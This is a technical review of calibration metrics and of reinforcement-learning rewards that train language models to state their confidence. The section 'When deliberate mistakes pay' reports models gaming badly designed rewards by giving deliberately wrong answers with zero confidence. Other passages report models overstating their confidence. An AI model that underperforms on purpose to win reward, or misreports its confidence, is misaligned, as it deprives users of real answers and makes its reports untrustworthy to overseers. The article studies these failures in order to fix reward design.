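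Testoni and Calixto interpret these increases as worse calibration, but lower accuracy also raises the Brier score when a model is right most of the time. If each model had always stated its accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score would still have risen, by about 20% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 11% for GPT-5.1. OpenBioLLM-70B's actual score rose by more than that, so its confidence became less informative relative to its base rate. GPT-5.1's rose by less, so the increase doesn't show that its calibration got worse.

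## What happens when a model is trained on the Brier score

The Brier score can also be used to train a model. Most reasoning models are trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program grades the answers, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward does not discourage the model from claiming to be certain.

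Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. Their model reasons about the question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

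### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The correctness term has to make this unprofitable. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The Brier score is proper, so for any given answer the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability of being correct.

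This doesn't work with every proper score. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 0.1 − 0.230 − 0.095 = −0.225, which is less than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The table compares four rewards, assuming honest confidence.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − logarithmic score | −Brier alone |
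|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.193 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.089 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 | −0.09 |

When a model's confidence p is low, a correct answer receives a larger penalty than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the maximum difference between the two penalties. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough.

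A bounded score is not enough, because its weight also matters. Doubling the Brier penalty gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. The largest safe weight is 1, but it leaves only a weak incentive to answer hard questions correctly. At that weight, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when the reward depends on correctness alone.

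*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same reward from decisions about when to answer. Suppose a system gives the model's answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and withholding the answer earns 0. The RLCR reward is twice the average of this score over all values of t from 0 to 1.

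### When deliberate mistakes pay

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic score as a reward in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and could then either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its Brier score, ECE and accuracy were all 0.00. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a Brier score of 0.22.

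The same collapse occurred on real questions when they rewarded only a low Brier score, even though the model had already been trained to answer correctly. Combining correctness with the logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on these questions. Accuracy with that combination was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find that a model made deliberate mistakes on real questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on questions that come with source texts, after removing some of the texts at random. Questions were harder when the missing texts contained the evidence for the answer.

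| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

This fits the theory. A deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than a real attempt when the chance of a correct answer is below 0.5 with the doubled Brier penalty, or below about 0.65 with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score should therefore reduce accuracy more, and both should reduce it most on hard questions. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the ordinary Brier reward lowered it by only one or two percentage points.

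### Mostly better calibration

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed none, one or both so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained one copy with RLCR and another on correctness alone. They then tested the two models on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets that neither had trained on, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

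| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets | None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

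RLCR improved both discrimination and calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from calibration. The model trained on correctness alone stated near-certainty for every answer, so its Brier score equalled its error rate, 0.37. Stating 63% every time would have lowered the score to 0.233 without separating any right answers from wrong ones. That reduction accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.16 difference between the two models' scores.

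On the other datasets, RLCR's average AUROC was almost the same as on HotpotQA, but its calibration was much worse, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. It answered 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so its ECE of 0.30 there must come mostly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA it answered only 12% correctly, so its ECE of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence. The model had not learned to adjust its confidence enough for the difficulty of new kinds of questions.

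In the paper's appendix, RLCR's Brier score on five of the six datasets was no better than the model would have got by always stating its accuracy on that dataset as its confidence. The exception was TriviaQA, where RLCR scored 0.20 and this baseline would have scored 0.24. The baseline is demanding, but the comparison shows how much miscalibration remained. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new datasets is often still high.

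The extra discussion of uncertainty explains only part of the gain. When the experimenters told the RLCR model to skip it, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they added the discussion to the model trained on correctness alone, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Whether a separate evaluator does as well

Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, the classifier nearly matched RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 and a Brier score of 0.22. On the six other datasets, it was clearly worse than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.27.

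The order was different when they trained on mathematics problems.

| Evaluator | AUROC, mathematics | Brier score, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | Brier score, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| RLCR | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

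Here the classifier discriminated better than plain RLCR on mathematics. RLCR caught up after a warm-up in which the model learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. But the warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model had started to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

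In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result for separate training. They trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone and added a small output head that learned to predict whether each answer was correct. In one training run on mathematics, the head had an AUROC of 0.902 and a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.837 and 0.181 for RLCR. On programming problems, the head's Brier score was 0.155, slightly worse than RLCR's average of 0.146 over three runs.

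Damani and colleagues don't report a test of ordinary recalibration. Recalibration could have done little for the stated confidence of the model trained on correctness alone, because that confidence was nearly constant. It might have helped more with the average probability that this model gave to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, that signal had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but a Brier score of 0.36. By the bound used earlier for the Anthropic arithmetic results, perfect recalibration would have brought that score to about 0.20 or lower, as good as RLCR's 0.21. On new subjects, however, the signal's average AUROC was only 0.60, against RLCR's 0.68.

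### Confidences that cluster at a few values

A model can learn only from the confidences it states during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three models before this training and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They also prove, for a simplified model, that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

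For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model says 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. Stating 0.3 earns a higher reward on average, but because the model rarely does so, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise, and its confidences stayed at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In their final results, however, RLCR led to better discrimination than training on correctness alone, with an average AUROC of 0.824 compared with 0.732 over eight mathematics benchmarks.

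Other researchers saw less progress. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps, during which the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. According to the paper, these runs were only lightly tuned.

Damani and colleagues had checked for clustering in their own model. After RLCR on HotpotQA, its confidences covered the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. The starting model may explain the difference. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model Wang and colleagues used, the ECE on HotpotQA after RLCR was 0.23 instead of 0.03. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.236 the model would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

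Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for its right answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model also learns to state low confidence. On the mathematics benchmarks, this lowered RLCR's Brier score from 0.144 to 0.128 and its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086, and raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

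Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, measures confidence by comparing the probabilities of two special tokens for high and low confidence, much as P(True) compares "True" and "False", instead of asking the model to write a number. Training can then adjust this probability directly to reduce the squared error, and the model doesn't have to write a better number first. In mathematics, CREDO gave an operator 372 possible cut-offs, compared with 15 from RLCR's confidences. In the same run as the separate head, CREDO had an AUROC of 0.933 and a Brier score of 0.088.

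However, the small number of values was probably not RLCR's main weakness. Fan and colleagues also replaced the model's written confidence with the average implied by its probabilities for each digit, which removes most ties. RLCR's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but its Brier score stayed at 0.171.

### Credit for the answer and for the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so a badly chosen confidence also affects the reasoning before it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly eight times, stating a confidence of 0.9 seven times and 0.2 once. The response with 0.2 earns a reward of 0.36, while the others earn 0.99. Because 0.36 is below the average for the eight responses, training makes that whole response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

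Ma and colleagues argue that such interference lowers accuracy. Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. They report that its accuracy on mathematics is 4.3% higher than RLCR's and about the same as that of training on correctness alone. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) separates the rewards in a similar way for a model that states its confidence first, partly so that the model can't improve its calibration by giving evasive answers.

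Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with reducing overconfidence. They assume that more confident responses are more often correct, so making those responses less likely lowers both average confidence and accuracy. But their calculation of how to reduce the calibration error treats accuracy as fixed, although higher accuracy would also reduce overconfidence. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the p² result, which shows that the two goals are compatible at the optimum. Before training reaches that optimum, pursuing one goal may still interfere with the other.

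DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed, because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper score. It penalizes the distance between the model's confidence and a target that mixes the question's success rate with the response's outcome. With equal weights and a success rate of 60%, the target is again 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by always giving a confidence of 0.8, the more common target, when it should give 0.6.

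Damani and colleagues had also tried a form of separation. Starting from the model trained on correctness alone, they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, both worse than RLCR's. They suggest that learning the two skills together may help, or that the earlier training had made the model less able to explore other confidence levels. DCPO trains both parts at once, so this result doesn't show whether its separation works.

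DCPO had no clear advantage over RLCR in later comparisons on Qwen3-8B. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DCPO was more accurate (72.2% against 68.2%) but had a worse Brier score (0.198 against 0.171). In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR was slightly better on both measures, with an accuracy of 65.3% against 64.7% and a Brier score of 0.144 against 0.147.

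## Which score suits which decision

Operators usually collect a model's confidence to make a decision, such as whether to show an answer to a user. Suppose showing a wrong answer carries a loss of c, withholding a correct one carries a loss of 1 − c, and the other two outcomes carry no loss. At c = 0.9, showing a wrong answer is nine times as bad as withholding a correct one.

If an answer is correct with probability p, showing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and withholding it has an expected loss of p(1 − c). Showing it has the lower expected loss when p is above c. An operator who takes the stated probabilities at face value should therefore use c, the loss from showing a wrong answer, as the threshold and show every answer with a stated probability of at least c.

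In the ten-answer example with c = 0.9, the overconfident ranker assigns 0.99 to the correct answers and 0.90 to the wrong ones, so the operator shows all ten. Each of the five wrong answers adds a loss of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.45 per answer. The constant evaluator assigns 0.5 to every answer, so the operator shows none. Each of the five withheld correct answers adds a loss of 0.1, so the average loss is only 0.05, although this evaluator's scores do not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

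A cut-off of 0.95 would reduce the ranker's loss to 0, but finding that cut-off requires labelled answers as well as a good ranking.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The evaluator with the lowest loss depends on c. The table assumes that the operator uses c as the cut-off.

| c | Constant evaluator | Two-level evaluator | Overconfident ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
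| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Average over all c | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.203 |

People who test an evaluator often don't know what c will be. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that such costs are hard to determine even in banking, where they can change with the economy. One option is to average the loss over every c from 0 to 1, with equal weight.

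For a correct answer with stated probability q, the operator loses 1 − c whenever c is above q. For a wrong answer, the operator loses c whenever c is at or below q. The averages over all c are

- correct answer: ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2
- wrong answer: ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2

Each loss is half the squared error, so the average loss is half the Brier score. The bottom row of the table matches this, since the three Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.405.

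Doubling both costs, to 2c and 2(1 − c), makes the average loss equal to the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, use these doubled costs, partly because at c = 0.5 each mistake then has a cost of 1, so the loss equals the error rate. Flores and colleagues use the smaller costs and still state that the average equals the Brier score, but the proof in their appendix equates the score with twice the average. The missing factor of 2 doesn't affect comparisons between evaluators, but it matters when converting a Brier score into an expected cost.

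The logarithmic score also averages the same losses, but weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead of equally. A threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score. Accuracy uses only the loss at c = 0.5, where both mistakes are equally bad. This fits Kadavath and colleagues, who accept answers with P(True) above 0.5.

### The thresholds behind AUROC

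For calibrated evaluators, AUROC is an average loss too. Pick an answer at random, set c to the probability the evaluator gave it, and work out the loss over the whole test set at that c. With the original costs of c and 1 − c, averaging over all the answers gives

AUROC = 1 − (average loss) / (2π(1 − π))

The two-level evaluator gives 0.2 to half of the answers and 0.8 to the other half, and its loss is 0.10 at both thresholds. Its AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.5 = 0.80, as before. The formula requires calibrated scores, so for the overconfident ranker it would give 0.55 instead of the correct value of 1.

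Hand derived this relationship and concluded that AUROC is an incoherent measure of how well classifiers make decisions. The thresholds come from the evaluator's own probabilities, so AUROC weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for each evaluator. But the harm of showing a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for, not on which evaluator rated it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the person with the larger number taller.

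The effect appears in two calibrated evaluators from earlier, the two-level one and the one with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Calibrated evaluator | Average loss at its own probabilities | Average loss over all c |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Evenly spread | 0.083 | 0.083 |

AUROC measures the two-level evaluator only at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, but measures the evenly spread one at every threshold. On that basis, the evenly spread evaluator scores higher. When both are measured over the same even mix of thresholds, the two-level evaluator does slightly better, which is why it has the better Brier score.

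Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Hand thought equal weights were unrealistic because they treat extreme costs as just as likely as moderate ones, so the standard version weights each c by 6c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. An H measure of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two-level evaluator scores 0.41 and the evenly spread one 0.36.

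The H measure can't replace the Brier score, however, because it doesn't detect miscalibration, and neither does AUROC. The H measure is calculated as if the operator had found the best cut-off for every c, so the overconfident ranker would get a perfect 1.

### Choosing how many answers to show

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that operators always use the best cut-off. Suppose instead that the operator picks an answer at random and uses its probability as the cut-off, whatever c is. With the doubled costs and every c equally likely, the expected loss is

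π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUROC) + 1/2

If the same rule for choosing a cut-off at random is applied to every evaluator, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises. But choosing a cut-off at random is a poor way to run a system, since even a perfect ranker would lose 0.25 on a balanced test set.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a more sensible rule with the same property. The operator shows a share 1 − c of the answers, starting with the highest-rated, and so shows fewer answers when mistakes cost more. The formula for the loss is the same as before, but with 1/3 in place of 1/2. The next table compares this rule with three others, again with doubled costs and every c equally likely.

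| How the operator sets the cut-off | Constant evaluator | Two-level evaluator | Overconfident ranker | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Error rate at 0.5 |
| At c | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.405 | Brier score |
| To show a share 1 − c of the answers | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.083 | AUROC |
| At the best value for each c | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | Brier score after ideal recalibration |

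(For tied answers, the third row assumes that the operator chooses among them at random.)

The ranker is the worst evaluator if the operator trusts its stated probabilities, but the best if the operator uses only the order in which it ranks answers. The difference between the second and fourth rows is the reliability term, the extra loss from taking the probabilities at face value. For the ranker, that loss is the whole 0.405.

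Real classifiers can also swap ranks in this way. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012), the journal version of this work, compares a naive Bayes classifier with a decision tree on the same data. Naive Bayes had the better AUROC (0.791 against 0.671) but the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). With the cut-off at c, the loss is the Brier score, so the tree did better. With the cut-off set by the share of cases, naive Bayes had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. This was also lower than the tree's loss under any rule tested, so choosing by Brier score alone would have missed the best combination of classifier and rule.

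In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) later accepted that AUROC is coherent for screening, where limited resources fix the share of people or transactions that can be investigated. They still object that it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption they call "seldom if ever appropriate". A bank that can investigate 1% of its transactions has little interest in how a classifier would perform if the bank investigated 70%. The remaining disagreement is about whether weighting all shares equally is a useful default. The same question arises about the Brier score, which weights all costs equally.

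### Thresholds that nobody would use

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows that the Brier score can favour the wrong test. In a hypothetical example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. One test detects 50% of the sick patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones, while the other detects 95% of the sick and clears 50% of the healthy. The Brier score favours the first test, but doctors should prefer the second because missing the disease is far worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

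The test that misses half of the sick patients gets the better (lower) Brier score. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, that test scores 0.14 and the sensitive one 0.41. If each result instead counts as the actual chance of disease after it, the scores are closer, at 0.117 and 0.139, but the order is the same. Most patients are healthy, so a test that rarely raises false alarms makes fewer mistakes overall.

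Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, which measures performance at a threshold the doctor chooses:

net benefit = (share of all patients with a true positive) − (share with a false positive) · c/(1 − c)

A threshold of 5% means missing the disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. At that threshold, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the other test has 0.098. Net benefit equals π − loss/(1 − c), where π is the share of patients who are sick and c is the threshold, so at any single threshold it ranks tests in the same order as the loss does.

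Flores and colleagues interpret the problem as one of averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. (Assel and colleagues themselves emphasise the score's dependence on how common the disease is, and say they are not arguing against it in general.) Flores and colleagues' solution is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b. With the doubled costs, the average loss over this range is

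B[a, b] = (1/(b − a)) · average of [(y − q′)² − (y − y′)²]

Here q′ is the stated probability, with values below a raised to a and values above b lowered to b, and y′ is the outcome adjusted the same way. When a = 0 and b = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score.

Over a range from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the other test 0.18, which is the order doctors would want. Flores and colleagues recalculated all of Assel and colleagues' comparison this way and found nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. However, their simulated risk models differ from the originals (the well-calibrated one has a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.139), so the result for the two tests, which anyone can check by hand, is more convincing.

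Flores and colleagues also applied the bounded score to a real disagreement over how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer her the drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models on data from a US screening consortium. One, which they had adjusted to perform well near 2%, had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Its bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, however, was about 18% better than theirs.

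The choice of range can decide the result, as it does for the three evaluators in the ten-answer example:

| Range of c | Constant evaluator | Two-level evaluator | Overconfident ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.405 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.567 |
| 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

At these strict thresholds the two-level evaluator is no more useful than the constant one, because it never gives a probability above 0.8, so the operator never shows anything. The ranker goes from worst to best when the range starts just above 0.90. An evaluator's developers should therefore choose the range before they see the results, or plot the loss against c.

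A bounded score also doesn't reward accuracy outside its range. If the lowest plausible threshold is 0.8, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores the same whether it is assigned a probability of 0.1 or 0.7. Flores and colleagues prove that the score is proper but not strictly proper. This makes it suitable for choosing between evaluators for a particular use, but less suitable if people will read the probabilities themselves.

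### Costs that grow without limit

The scale of the costs matters as well as the range. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same decision about when to answer, but a correct answer always earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and at t = 0.99 it is 99. At any single threshold the best decision is the same as with costs of c and 1 − c. Averaging evenly over thresholds, however, gives a different score:

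- correct answer: q
- wrong answer: q + ln(1 − q)

Higher scores are better, and an evaluator that always leads to abstention scores 0. A correct answer scores at most 1, but a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 scores −3.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All twelve had negative scores on the obscure factual questions of SimpleQA, so an operator facing this mix of thresholds would have done better to show no answers. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, which means it gave near-certain confidence to many of its wrong answers.

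Wu and colleagues list the Brier score as having no basis in decision theory, but the derivation above provides one. Their score and the Brier score rest on different assumptions about what users have in common. Suppose each answer suggests a laboratory test that costs c to run and is worth 1 if the answer is right. Acting on a wrong answer wastes c, and ignoring a right one forgoes 1 − c. If users' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss is proportional to the Brier score. Wu and colleagues' score fits better if every user instead gains the same net amount from a right answer and some would suffer enormous harm from a wrong one.

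### Matching the score to the use

If the operator of a chatbot or an automated agent knows c, the loss at that threshold is the best measure. It includes every mistake that matters for the decision and no others. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores models this way at a required threshold τ, with the payoffs behind the RLCR reward: 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The average is

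utility = (share of questions answered) · (accuracy on those − τ)

Showing answers therefore gives positive utility only if their accuracy is above τ. When all the evaluators judge the same answers, utility is a constant minus the threshold loss, so both rank the evaluators in the same order. At τ = 0.9 the overconfident ranker has a utility of −0.40, because the operator shows every answer and only half are right.

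The decisions a system makes are worth measuring as well as its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering when they should have abstained. On two hard benchmarks, their utility became sharply negative. If ordinary software compared the confidence with the threshold for answering, the system would avoid this failure, but it would still depend on good calibration.

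The Brier score is the natural choice if users differ in how bad they find a wrong answer compared with a withheld right one, or if nobody yet knows how people will use the answers. In these cases, whether one user should act on an answer doesn't depend on the probabilities of other answers. If the operator can rule out some thresholds, the bounded version is better. For example, a medical advice service doesn't need to know how the model performs at c = 0.2, where showing a wrong answer is only a quarter as bad as withholding a right one.

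When staff can check a limited number of answers a day and start with the lowest-rated, only the order of the ratings matters. Whether they check an answer rated 0.4, for example, depends on how many others are rated lower. AUROC suits this case if the number they can check varies widely. If that number is known, a better measure is how many wrong answers they find among those they check.

For example, suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 answers, half of which are wrong. An "error spotter" gives its lowest probability to 20 of the wrong answers and the same higher probability to the other 80. A "success spotter" gives its highest probability to 20 of the correct answers and the same lower probability to the other 80. Both have an AUROC of 0.70 and, if calibrated, a Brier score of 0.1875.

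| Answers that staff can check | Wrong answers found, error spotter | Wrong answers found, success spotter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 80 | 42.5 | 50 |

The error spotter is much better when the budget is small, and the success spotter is much better when it is large. Averaged over all budgets, each finds 60% of the wrong answers. Hand's general formula for this average, in the notation used here, is (1 − π)/2 + π·AUROC. A team that can check only 20 answers could not use either AUROC or the Brier score to choose between the two evaluators.

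### What to report

Developers of language models rarely publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The GPT-4 report had included it, but later releases did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. This takes little extra work for most benchmarks, since they already check whether each answer is correct and only need the model's confidence as well.

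A single calibration score would not be enough for someone choosing an evaluator. When researchers can't know how readers will use the probabilities, a useful report would include:

- the base rate π and the number of answers, because every Brier score depends on π and small test sets are noisy
- the Brier score next to π(1 − π), the score from always stating the base rate
- AUROC, for readers who will set their own cut-offs or review a varying share of the answers
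- a calibration plot, which shows the share of correct answers at each level of stated probability
- the Brier score after recalibration, with the correction fitted on some answers and scored on others

In a calibration plot, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The plot shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, which matters to an operator with a strict threshold. An evaluator that is well calibrated up to 0.8 and overconfident above that may be fine for an operator whose threshold is 0.6 but dangerous for one whose threshold is 0.95.

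The recalibrated score shows how much of the loss an operator could avoid by recalibrating on labelled data. An operator should choose the overconfident ranker if they have labelled answers from the same kind of questions, and the two-level evaluator otherwise.

The report should also state where the probabilities came from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence expressed in its text is not, or the reverse. Chatbot users normally see only the text, so a good score for P(True) doesn't show that they can trust a stated confidence of 90%.
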